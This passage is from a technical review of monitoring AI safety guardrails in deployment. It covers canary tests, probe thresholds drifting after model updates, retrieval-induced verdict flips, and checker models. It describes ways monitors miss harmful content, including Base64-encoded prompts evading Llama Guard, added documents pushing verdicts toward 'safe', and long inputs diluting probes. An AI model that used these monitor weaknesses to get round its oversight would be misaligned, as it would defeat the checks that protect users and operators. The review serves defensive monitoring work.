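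That fault also shows how several layers can fail together. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4* lists the guardrails that the repair reconnected, including products from Lakera, IBM and Microsoft. All of them relied on the same code to extract the text. An operator who had installed two of them, so that one could catch what the other missed, would have lost both on this type of request.

### What simpler tests overlooked

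Liao compared full canary contracts with partial checks on five cases: the NeMo and Invariant cases, plus one each from CrewAI, Haystack and LangChain, which are frameworks for building agents and other language-model applications. Ordinary functional tests passed in all five because the applications still worked. Checking only whether the guardrail had detected the marker missed the faults in NeMo and Haystack, which occurred after detection. The partial checks also did not show that the repairs had worked.

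This is good evidence that normal software tests can miss a disconnected guardrail. It is weaker evidence that the contracts work, because Liao wrote each one already knowing the fault and its repair. A case also entered the study only if its contract distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one, so the comparison doesn't show how often contracts would find a fault that nobody had reported.

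A follow-up comes closer to testing that. Liao set the audit rule in advance and then went through 300 recently closed code changes, 186 of which the developers had adopted. A keyword search found 27 candidates. Liao excluded 23 and confirmed one new case, and three were still under investigation. A separate random sample of 55 adopted changes contained no confirmed cases, which is compatible with a true share of up to about 5%.

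These numbers don't measure how common such failures are in deployed systems. Liao chose the 18 cases partly because they were feasible to reproduce. All of them come from faults that somebody had noticed and fixed, so the study cannot include guardrails that are still disconnected. Liao also ran the software in tests, not in companies' live systems, so the study doesn't record what got through to users.

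None of the 18 cases shows a guardrail that worked and later broke. Liao tested only the version just before each repair and the repaired version, so the guardrail may never have worked on the affected path before the repair. LiteLLM's notes describe guardrails as "once again" receiving the text, which suggests that they had received it before, but the notes do not identify a version in which they did.

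A test with a known correct answer can detect a guardrail that was already disconnected last month, but an alarm that compares today's block rate with last month's cannot.

### Running the check on a live system

Liao proposes canary contracts as regression tests, which developers run when software changes. They could also run continuously as seeded tests in a live system, though this is an inference from the study, which did not try it. A live system has only one version, so the operator would replace the version pair with a recorded correct result. The procedure could look like this:

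1. The operator lists every route by which content enters or leaves the system, including each request format, tool calls, tool responses, file uploads and streamed answers.
2. Every few minutes, a test program sends a harmless marker along one route, in that place and nowhere else.
3. The program looks in the guardrail's log for a match and notes which rule produced it.
4. It then checks at the far end whether the answer arrived or the tool ran.
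5. It repeats the request without the marker. This request should pass, because otherwise a guardrail that blocks everything would look healthy.

If the log has no match and the marker gets through, the evidence was probably lost before detection. If the log has a match but the marker still gets through, that suggests a fault in the step from verdict to action, as in NeMo. If the marker is stopped but the log has no match, another layer stopped it and the test has to be redesigned.

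The test also has to check whether the action was actually stopped, because a decision to block it doesn't always stop it. *ToolContractGate* notes that even in its normal mode, the host program has to carry out the gate's decision. To test tool calls, the operator would need a dummy tool with no real effects, so that a failed test doesn't, for example, send a payment.

Testing an output check is harder because the model first has to produce the marker. If the test asked for something harmful, the model would often refuse, and the output check would never receive the text it was supposed to block. A harmless marker, such as an invented password, avoids this problem because repeating it should not trigger a refusal.

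Parts of this procedure already exist. Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* tells operators to send a sentence containing the word "password" to a deployed guardrail. The response shows that the sentence was blocked and which rule blocked it. This test is manual, and it uses an endpoint for guardrail checks, so it does not show whether the company's application sends its traffic there. Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) recommends sending known bad content through the production settings after every LiteLLM upgrade. It bases this on public bug reports, including one in which LiteLLM called Amazon's Bedrock guardrail and then discarded the result.

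Anthropic has built a marker into its service. Its *handle streaming refusals* gives developers a fixed string that always triggers a refusal, so that they can test whether their application handles one properly. Because the refusal is guaranteed, the string tests only the steps after the verdict, not the classifier's judgement. Frichette warns that an attacker who can insert this public string into a conversation can force refusals until someone resets the conversation. Operators should therefore keep their own markers secret and change them from time to time.

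### How fast it would work, and what it would miss

A complete disconnection is easy to detect because a fixed rule should catch its marker every time. One failure, repeated once to rule out a network problem, is enough. With a test on each route every minute, the operator would know within a few minutes. A classifier that normally misses some attacks has to fail many more tests before the operator can be sure it has got worse.

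*litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)* (Eric-c, 2026) describes a fault that such a test would have exposed immediately. Two of LiteLLM's content filters expected a label that ordinary chat requests did not carry, so they exited without scanning those requests. A single chat message containing a banned word was enough to reveal the fault.

Partial failures take longer to detect. If the fault affects one server in 20, and requests go to servers at random, each test has a 5% chance of reaching the faulty one. The operator then needs 59 tests, or about an hour at one test a minute, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

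The procedure can miss a fault if no test uses the affected route. When *ToolContractGate* switched off its check on where a tool description came from, the test results did not change, because none of the 45 test calls involved a description from the wrong source. New request formats are the most likely gap in a live system, since the operator may not know that an upgrade has added one. Eight of Liao's 18 cases involved such newly supported inputs. Tracking how much text the guardrail checks can help reveal these gaps. In the LiteLLM fault, the number of guardrail calls would have looked normal, but the number of characters checked would have fallen.

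Test traffic can also differ from real traffic in important ways. For example, if a gateway attaches guardrails to particular accounts, a test under one account does not cover the others.

Finally, a marker has to be easy to recognise. Otherwise, a failed test could mean either a broken connection or a weak detector. Because the markers are easy, a guardrail can pass all of these tests while missing most disguised attacks, or after a model update has shifted its scores relative to the threshold.

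## Experiments with fixed guardrails when the model or its inputs change

Researchers can measure how far a model update shifts a guardrail's scores by keeping the guardrail and the test prompts fixed and replacing only the model. This matters most for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states instead of its text. Probes are popular because they need so little computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that a simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. Shire and Kim note that Google researchers have said their own findings informed the probes deployed in Gemini.

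After a model is updated, a probe receives different activations for the same text because the updated model computes them, while a separate text classifier still receives the same words.

### How a probe gets its threshold

Shire and Kim built their probes in three steps:

1. They fed a model 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and recorded the internal states at one layer, averaged over the words of the prompt. This turns each prompt into a list of several thousand numbers.
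2. They rescaled these numbers and used most of the prompts to fit a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight. A prompt's score is the weighted sum plus a constant, and a higher score means that the prompt looks more harmful.
3. They scored a separate set of harmless prompts and set the threshold at the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reached.

The probe flags every prompt that scores at or above the threshold. With 1,000 harmless prompts, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual prompts can move it. Shire and Kim redrew the set 1,000 times to average out this effect.

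They then froze the weights, the rescaling and the threshold, swapped in the updated model, and measured again.

### Sixteen updates with a frozen probe

The study covers 16 public updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim ran two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. They counted a case as failing closed if the false-block rate at least doubled, and as failing open if it fell by at least half.

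In the first phase, six of the seven updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into a version that follows instructions. The threshold failed closed in 8 of 9 cases. In the second phase, nearly all the updates started from models that already followed instructions. The threshold failed closed in 2 of 9 cases, failed open in 1, and stayed within the limits in 6.

The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base model Mistral-7B with its instruction-following version. Detection also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, because the scores of harmful prompts went up too. Detection improved in all ten cases that failed closed, so the harm there was to users with harmless requests, most of all those who asked about sensitive subjects. The XSTest test set includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. At one of Mistral's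 middle layers, the probe flagged 5.3% of these prompts before the model was replaced and 48.0% after.

The average false-block rate can also hide a much larger increase on one set of prompts. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the average rose by only about 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's harmless prompts more than twice as often.

Only the update of Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 failed open. The false-block rate fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, and detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. One case is too few to establish how often this happens, and the count depends on how the probe is applied to the prompt. When Shire and Kim applied the probe to only the last position instead of averaging over the user's message, two more updates in the second phase failed open and none failed closed.

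The two phases are not good evidence that instruction training does more damage than later updates. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare prompt, without the formatting that instruction-following models expect. They also had no written rule for choosing the updates in that phase, whereas they fixed the list for the second phase before they had any scores from it.

A separate experiment suggests that the content of the training matters. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one base model on general instructions and on two collections of safety data. The safety data pushed the false-block rate 5 to 7 times further from its target than the general instructions did, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the largest error came after only 25 training steps. Their interpretation is that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. They trained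 each version only once, so the ratio is rough.

An operator would probably notice shifts this large in the block rate, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, the largest rise would raise the block rate from about 1% to 15%, and the fail-open case would lower it from about 1.1% to 0.09%. But the operator would see either change only after the update went live, and might welcome the fall as a sign of fewer mistaken blocks.

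### Why AUROC barely moved

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-block rate at every possible threshold. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC therefore measures how well the probe ranks prompts and does not depend on the threshold in use.

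AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases. In the fail-open case, it fell from 0.978 to 0.973 while detection halved.

If an update shifts a guardrail's scores, a fixed threshold can flag more harmless prompts than before. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 0.5, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new harmless mean, and it flags about 3.4% of harmless prompts.

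| What the update does | False-block rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Raises all scores by 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Lowers all scores by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| Raises only harmless scores by 0.5 | 3.4% | 75% | 0.961 |

As long as harmful and harmless scores shift equally, their order stays the same and so does AUROC.

An earlier benchmark, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), relied mainly on AUROC. Duan froze probes for four safety tasks on two models and tested them after twelve kinds of update, covering 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample. Among probes that started with an AUROC of at least 0.75, Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a big drop and a final value below 0.70 as an operational failure.

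By these criteria, the damage depended heavily on the kind of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused big drops in 1.9% of combinations and no operational failures. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights caused big drops in 43%, or 54% when the underlying model was also quantised, and left about one probe in seven below 0.70. Probes for personal information had big drops in 57% of combinations, compared with 8% for probes that separate dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous.

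Duan's criteria are a reasonable test of whether a probe can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They would not have flagged any of Shire and Kim's 18 cases. AUROC also fell much less after Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning, with a median fall of about 0.009 compared with Duan's 0.037. The studies used different models, data and tasks, and Shire and Kim could not determine which of these differences explains the gap.

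AUROC can also make probes seem more reusable than they are. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On XSTest, AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts inside the models had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos concludes that such probes can be reused. That holds for ranking prompts, but on another test set the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, so an operator who reuses a probe's weights may still need a new threshold.

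### Checking the threshold without new labels

Much of the damage comes down to two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes each harmless prompt's old score *x* and replaces it with

$$\mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. Counting how many of these adjusted scores reach the old threshold gives the modelled false-block rate.

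The change in spread matters because the threshold is far out in the tail. In the example, a shift of 0.5 alone gives a false-block rate of 3.4%, but the rate is about 6.4% if the standard deviation also grows by 20%.

Shire and Kim predicted in advance that the two-moment model would do well on 63 combinations of update and layer in the second phase. Its estimates came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a simpler model that used only the shift in the mean. Many of the 63 were easy because they had barely moved. Of the 22 that had moved, the two-moment model succeeded on 17 and the simpler model on 9. The two-moment model needs scores from after the update, so it can be used to explain the change but not to forecast it.

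An operator can turn the same idea into a check. After an update, the operator runs the stored harmless prompts through the new model and calculates the new mean and standard deviation. Assuming normally distributed scores, the estimated change in the false-block rate is

$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

where *T* is the threshold and Φ̄(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution more than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, *G* is about 3.4, so it would raise one.

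Shire and Kim compared this check with others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. They used separate harmless prompts to determine which combinations had really been damaged.

| Check | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Duan's two AUROC limits | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated change in the false-block rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
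| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the most damage but gives a false alarm for almost half of the harmless updates. Simple counting does about as well as the formula and needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, so an operator may prefer it.

Counting is error-prone because so few prompts score above the threshold. According to the planning rule in Berlin (2026), *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, an operator needs about 4/(*r*²*p*) harmless examples to measure a false-block rate *p* to within a relative error *r*. For a 1% rate, that means 1,600 examples for a relative error of 50% and 40,000 for 10%. With 1,000 examples, the relative error is about 63%, small enough to detect a rise from 1% to 15% but too large to distinguish 1% from 1.5%.

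These checks need no live traffic or new labelling, so an operator who controls the release can run them before anyone uses the new model. They do require access to the model's internal states, which a customer who uses the model only through a provider's interface normally lacks.

### Resetting the threshold

If the rate has moved, the operator can correct it by scoring the same stored prompts with the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. In all nine of Shire and Kim's first-phase cases, this brought the average false-block rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

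Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, extends this to the whole range of scores. Each new version of a classifier gets its own conversion table, so that 0.1% of harmless items always have a converted score of 0.5 or higher. Other software can then keep its thresholds from one version to the next. Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, where the measured rates came within 2.3% of targets ranging from 10% down to 0.1%. He did not show that it does equally well on a language-model guardrail.

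The operator calculates the false-block rate from harmless prompts alone, so restoring that rate does not prove that detection has recovered. In the last row of the example table, the update raised only the harmless scores. Resetting the threshold to 2.83 brings the false-block rate back to exactly 1%, but detection drops from 75% to 57%. The AUROC has fallen by only 0.022, less than half the drop that Duan would count as big.

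In the experiments, detection similarly fell after the Mistral update and a reset, from 39.6% to 35.1% on one dataset and from 71.3% to 62.6% on the other. In the remaining cases, it stayed close to its earlier level or rose. Duan's results suggest that losses can be larger. Across all updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 10 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-block rate, while their median AUROC fell by only 0.024.

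To find out whether detection has recovered, the operator needs to run prompts already labeled as harmful, such as the seeded tests from earlier, through the updated model at the new threshold.

Duan proposes a different repair, which converts the new model's internal states into the old model's format so the old probe can read them. It needs no labels, and it fixed all 111 combinations that needed repair by Duan's standard, which again used AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair, ranking was fine, but one version left the false-block rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case they examined, so an operator who uses this method still has to measure that rate afterwards.

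Another option is to build probes that depend less on a particular model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes built on "anchored coordinates", which describe a prompt by its relation to a set of reference examples, kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes. The anchored probes sometimes failed on a new model even though the information they needed was still there.

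The stored prompts also have to resemble current harmless traffic. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous concurrent study in which resetting worked only when the harmless inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated. Resetting on unlabelled live traffic instead confuses changes in the model with changes in what users send. In one test, the harmful share of the traffic rose from 1% to 5% between the two measurements. The automatic reset then set the threshold far too high, and detection fell to between 20% and 32%. All of these repairs also require the update and the reference data to come from a source the operator can trust.

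### The same guardrail with retrieved documents added

A guardrail's verdict can also change when nothing has been updated. Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, searching a collection of documents and adding the relevant passages to the user's question. If the guardrail also receives the passages, it evaluates a much longer text that contains the same request.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails this way. Three were versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, and two were OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-oss models, instructed to act as classifiers. The study added the five best-matching Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful queries and measured the flip rate, the share of items on which the verdict changed. Since the passages were harmless and the query was the same, the correct verdict should not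 have changed.

When the guardrails were used as input checks, the added text changed their verdict on an average of 10.9% of queries, with a range from 3% to 24%. An average of 72% of these changes were from a correct verdict to a wrong one. Llama Guard 4 did worst. It changed its verdict on 24% of queries, and about 90% of those changes were from correct to wrong. About 22 of every 100 harmful queries therefore got past it only because of the added text.

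To test output checks, She and colleagues collected 54,179 answers from eight models and showed each guardrail the same answer with and without the passages. The verdict changed in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from 5% to 15%. The answers had no labels, so the researchers judged 150 of the changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% went from correct to wrong. A guardrail's stability on inputs did not reliably predict its stability on outputs. For example, GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable input check but the least stable output check.

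The passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the input test with 1,569 harmless queries that sound harmful, about 14% of the verdicts changed. A third of those changes were for the worse, but most corrected a false block. An operator who looked only at complaints about false blocks could therefore believe the guardrail had improved.

A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Random passages also changed verdicts, though slightly less often than relevant ones for most of the output checks. Two attempted remedies helped little. Letting GPT-oss-120B reason for longer lowered its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input checks it raised the share of flips that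 went in the wrong direction.

The flip rate needs no labels, so an operator could measure it on live traffic by running the guardrail twice on a small sample, once with the documents and once without. A sudden rise would be a reason to investigate, although it would not show which of the two verdicts was right. Seeded tests should also include documents, formatted as they are in real requests, since a guardrail that catches a prompt on its own may miss it when the application adds documents.

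*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) later defined a similar flip measure for language models that judge safety, using short explanations of regional or recent terms that leave the correct verdict unchanged. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 scenarios in which the verdict should change because an agent learns something that makes a previously safe action dangerous. A guardrail that receives only the proposed action, as Llama Guard 4 did in one of the tests, cannot detect this change. A low flip rate is therefore a good sign only when the added context is irrelevant to safety.

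A probe can fail just because the input is long. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) summarises Google DeepMind's tests of probes trained on short inputs. On long inputs with harmful content, a probe that averages over the whole text missed 99%, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. A probe that learns which parts of the text to weight most heavily missed 88%. The best design, which averages over windows of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes the highest result, missed 3%. An operator whose seeded tests are all short would see no difference between these three probes, so the tests need to cover the lengths that real users send.

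## Experiments with a second model that checks the guardrail's decisions

Seeded tests cover only the requests that the operator thought to include. The operator could use a second model to check how the guardrail handles the requests that users actually send. This checker receives each request together with the guardrail's decision and estimates the probability that the decision is correct. It needs no access to the guardrail's internals, so it also works on a guardrail bought from a vendor. Privacy terms that forbid people from reading prompts may still allow a model to process them.

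### CorrectGuard's results on unfamiliar data

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft designed CorrectGuard for services whose traffic nobody is allowed to read or label, so the checker has to learn from other data. To simulate this, they held out each of their 13 public datasets in turn, trained the checker on the other 12, and had it assess the guardrail's decisions on the held-out one.

They did this for three open guardrails: IBM's Granite Guardian, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard. The checkers saw only the guardrails' yes-or-no decisions, as they would with a closed commercial product. There were three kinds of checker:

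- GPT-5.4, prompted with instructions and ten labelled examples of right and wrong decisions.
- A small neural network that read an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers representing the text, along with the guardrail's decision.
- Open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer "correct" or "incorrect".

A checker that always answers "correct" is right as often as the guardrail, so a useful checker has to be right more often than the guardrail. The table gives results for the most accurate version of the GPT-5.4 checker for each guardrail, averaged over the datasets.

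| Guardrail | Guardrail's accuracy | Checker's accuracy | Wrong decisions found | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 72% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 61% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% | 62% | 9 of 13 |

The best gain was about 25 percentage points. The checkers that need less compute gained less. The embedding network added 1 to 14 points, and the best fine-tuned model added 7 to 15. Another fine-tuned model did slightly worse than always answering "correct" for two of the guardrails.

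Deciding whether a yes-or-no verdict is right is almost the same task as classifying the prompt. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than guardrails with 2 to 20 billion parameters. An operator could use GPT-5.4 as the guardrail instead, but every user would have to wait for its verdict, whereas a checker can run afterwards or only on a sample.

Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For Granite Guardian, one of the two datasets without a gain was OpenOrca, which consists of ordinary harmless requests. This is a bad sign for live use, where most requests are harmless. If a guardrail is nearly always right on such requests, the checker has few errors to find and many chances to flag a correct decision by mistake.

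The embedding network and the fine-tuned models also estimated the probability that each decision was correct. Even in the best case, these probabilities differed from the true accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average, but they were more useful for ranking decisions. Across all decisions, the guardrails were wrong 33% to 44% of the time. By keeping only the highest-scoring decisions, the best checkers could retain 37.5% to 52.0% of the total, with an error rate of 15% among those retained. Faulkner and colleagues needed the true labels to find that cut-off, so an operator without labels would not know where to set it. They recommend CorrectGuard for choosing which decisions to send to a stronger evaluator, and advise against using it to estimate overall accuracy.

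### Checking fingerprints instead of text

Some privacy terms forbid even a model from reading the prompts. They may also rule out embeddings, because someone can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding. For this case, Faulkner and colleagues used BinaryShield, which removes personal information, computes the embedding, keeps only the sign of each number in it, and adds random noise. The checker receives the resulting string of 3,072 ones and zeros.

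With these fingerprints, the checker found only 14% to 29% of the wrong decisions. Its accuracy ranged from 0.5 points below the guardrail's to 3.1 points above it. At a 10% error rate, it could retain 14.4% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and less than 2% of the other two guardrails' decisions. The best checkers that weren't restricted to fingerprints retained 24% to 36%. Faulkner and colleagues suggest that a fingerprint keeps enough information to separate broad kinds of text but loses the finer cues that point to a mistake.

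### When wrong decisions are rare

The guardrails in these experiments were wrong on about a third of the items or more. On mostly harmless traffic, a deployed guardrail may be wrong far less often. Suppose 1% of its decisions are wrong, and a checker flags 72% of those but also 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 decisions, it flags 72 of the 100 wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones. Counting every flag as an error gives an error rate of 5.7%, almost six times the true rate.

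This checker is right 94.8% of the time, while one that labelled every decision "correct" would be right 99% of the time. It beats that baseline only if more than about 6.5% of the guardrail's decisions are wrong. The false-flag rate may also be higher than 5%, since the averages for Granite Guardian imply a rate of roughly 7% to 17% for the GPT-5.4 checker.

Even so, the flags help reviewers find mistakes. About 13% of the flagged decisions are wrong, compared with 1% overall, so a reviewer who reads only flagged decisions finds about 13 times as many errors per decision as one who reads a random sample.

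Watching the reported rate over time has the same weakness as watching the block rate. A rise from 5.7% to 6.3% could mean that the guardrail's errors have doubled, or only that the checker's false-flag rate has risen from 5% to 5.7%.

### Correcting the reported error rate

If the operator knows how often the checker is wrong, the true error rate follows from the reported one:

$$\text{true error rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false-flag rate}}$$

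Here the detection rate is the share of wrong decisions that the checker flags. In the example, the estimated share of decisions that are wrong is (5.67 − 5)/(72 − 5), or 1%. This is the same equation as for the block rate, with wrong decisions in place of harmful requests. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

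As with the block rate, a small mistake in one input can make the result negative. If the false-flag rate on live traffic is 4% and the operator enters 5%, the corrected error rate is −0.5%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and replaces negative results with zero. A guardrail operator who did the same would report no errors because of a mistake about the checker.

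Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of wrong answers changes, provided that the checker's two rates stay the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when those rates change. He had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one grader's detection rate exceeded its false-flag rate by only 9 points on one model's answers, but by 38 points on the other's. When he estimated the rates on one model and used them for both, one of the corrected comparisons ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

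CorrectGuard's performance varied sharply between datasets, so rates measured on public data are unlikely to fit an operator's own traffic, and the labels have to come from that traffic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) likewise assumes that the small sample labelled by people and the large sample labelled only by the judge come from the same model. Its method estimates the error rate and the judge's two rates together, and keeps the judge's rates within ranges that are plausible given the human labels.

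Even with labels from the right traffic, the correction can require more labels than simply counting errors without the checker. In the example, Lee and colleagues' formula for the correction's variance implies that the operator would have to label about 17,000 random decisions to know the error rate to within half a percentage point, even with unlimited checker output. Counting the errors directly would give the same precision with about 1,500 labels. The correction needs more because the true error rate is so small that even slight uncertainty about the false-flag rate is large by comparison.

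Fiedler's simulations favour a method that starts from the human count:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human rate}+\lambda\,(\text{checker's rate on all traffic}-\text{checker's rate on the labelled sample})$$

The factor λ sets the checker's weight and can shrink towards zero if the checker adds nothing. This avoids the worst of the instability but still requires human labels from the traffic being monitored. Faulkner and colleagues designed CorrectGuard for services that cannot provide these labels, so their checker can rank decisions there but cannot give a trustworthy error rate.

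The correction formula can fail when the check reports no failures. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automated quality check on a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The check reported no failures in 100 generated conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a detection rate and a false-flag rate of zero, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and can't estimate the true failure rate.

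In 125 of 220 conversations, the judging model wrote a note about a suspected bug, but the software that issued the pass-or-fail verdict did not read the notes. An operator who installs a checker should therefore test it from end to end on known mistakes, just as they would test the guardrail.

### Mistakes that guardrail and checker share

So far the checker has had the same chance of catching every wrong decision. Suppose that a new kind of disguised attack gets past the guardrail and raises its error rate from 1% to 2%, and that the disguise fools the checker too. The checker still finds 72 of the old errors but none of the 100 new ones, and there are now only 9,800 correct decisions that it could flag by mistake. The total number of flagged decisions falls from 567 to 562, so the reported error rate drops slightly even though the guardrail's actual error rate has doubled.

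How often two models make the same mistakes is an empirical question. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it on tasks in which a model picks the better of two answers. Across ten judges built from five open models, the average correlation between errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

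where *n* is the number of judges and ρ̄ the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5.

Stronger models shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation rose to 0.60.

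Buying the checker from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between leading models from different providers as between models from one provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer, which suggests that switching could help more. Both studies found that more accurate models share more errors. Using a different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that they tended to be wrong in the same places.

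Pairing a leading model with a much weaker one looks more promising. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of such pairs had a correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker model makes many more mistakes, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. None of these tests involved checking a guardrail. To test that, an operator would have to take labelled requests that the guardrail gets wrong, especially recent attacks, and count how many the checker catches.

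### Who checks the checker

A third model could check the second, but the third would also need checking. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, calls this an infinite monitoring chain and asks how much an operator can learn without knowing any of the correct answers.

If two checkers give opposite verdicts on a guardrail's decision, exactly one of them is wrong. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 decisions. Together they have made at least 600 mistakes, so at least one of them is wrong on 3% or more. If the operator requires an error rate below 3%, the disagreement is enough to show, without labels, that at least one checker fails the requirement, but not which one. Corrada-Emmanuel extends the reasoning to verdicts with three options. In an example with 25 comparisons, the pattern of answers alone proves that two graders cannot both be more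 than 50% accurate on every option.

Two checkers can agree on every decision and both be wrong, so agreement doesn't show that either is right. This limits what operators can learn by comparing a guardrail with a "shadow" version that makes decisions but doesn't enforce them. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents, uses disagreements between the two versions to pick cases for investigation, and states that measuring error rates requires known labels or independent review.

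If models are used to check other models, the final check has to rely on answers that do not come from a model. Seeded tests provide some of these answers, since the operator can include deliberate guardrail mistakes and see whether the checker flags them. Human labels provide others, but people make mistakes too. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the alarm could equally mean that the answer key is wrong.

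### Flagging unfamiliar requests

AdaptiveGuard measures how unlike its training data a request is, instead of judging whether the guardrail's decision was right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that had built a customer-service assistant. They started with a small test of Llama Guard, which detected 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12 of the same prompts encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

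AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier based on GPT-2, and it flags unfamiliar requests in four steps:

1. It turns each training prompt into a list of numbers by averaging the model's internal states at one layer.
2. It calculates the average position of the safe prompts and that of the unsafe ones, and how widely prompts normally scatter around them.
3. For a new prompt *x* with internal representation *f*(*x*), it calculates the distance to each average,

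$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

where μ_c is the average for class *c* (safe or unsafe) and Σ describes the scatter. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which prompts normally vary little.

4. It flags the prompt if even the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, which in the best version only 1% of training prompts exceeded.

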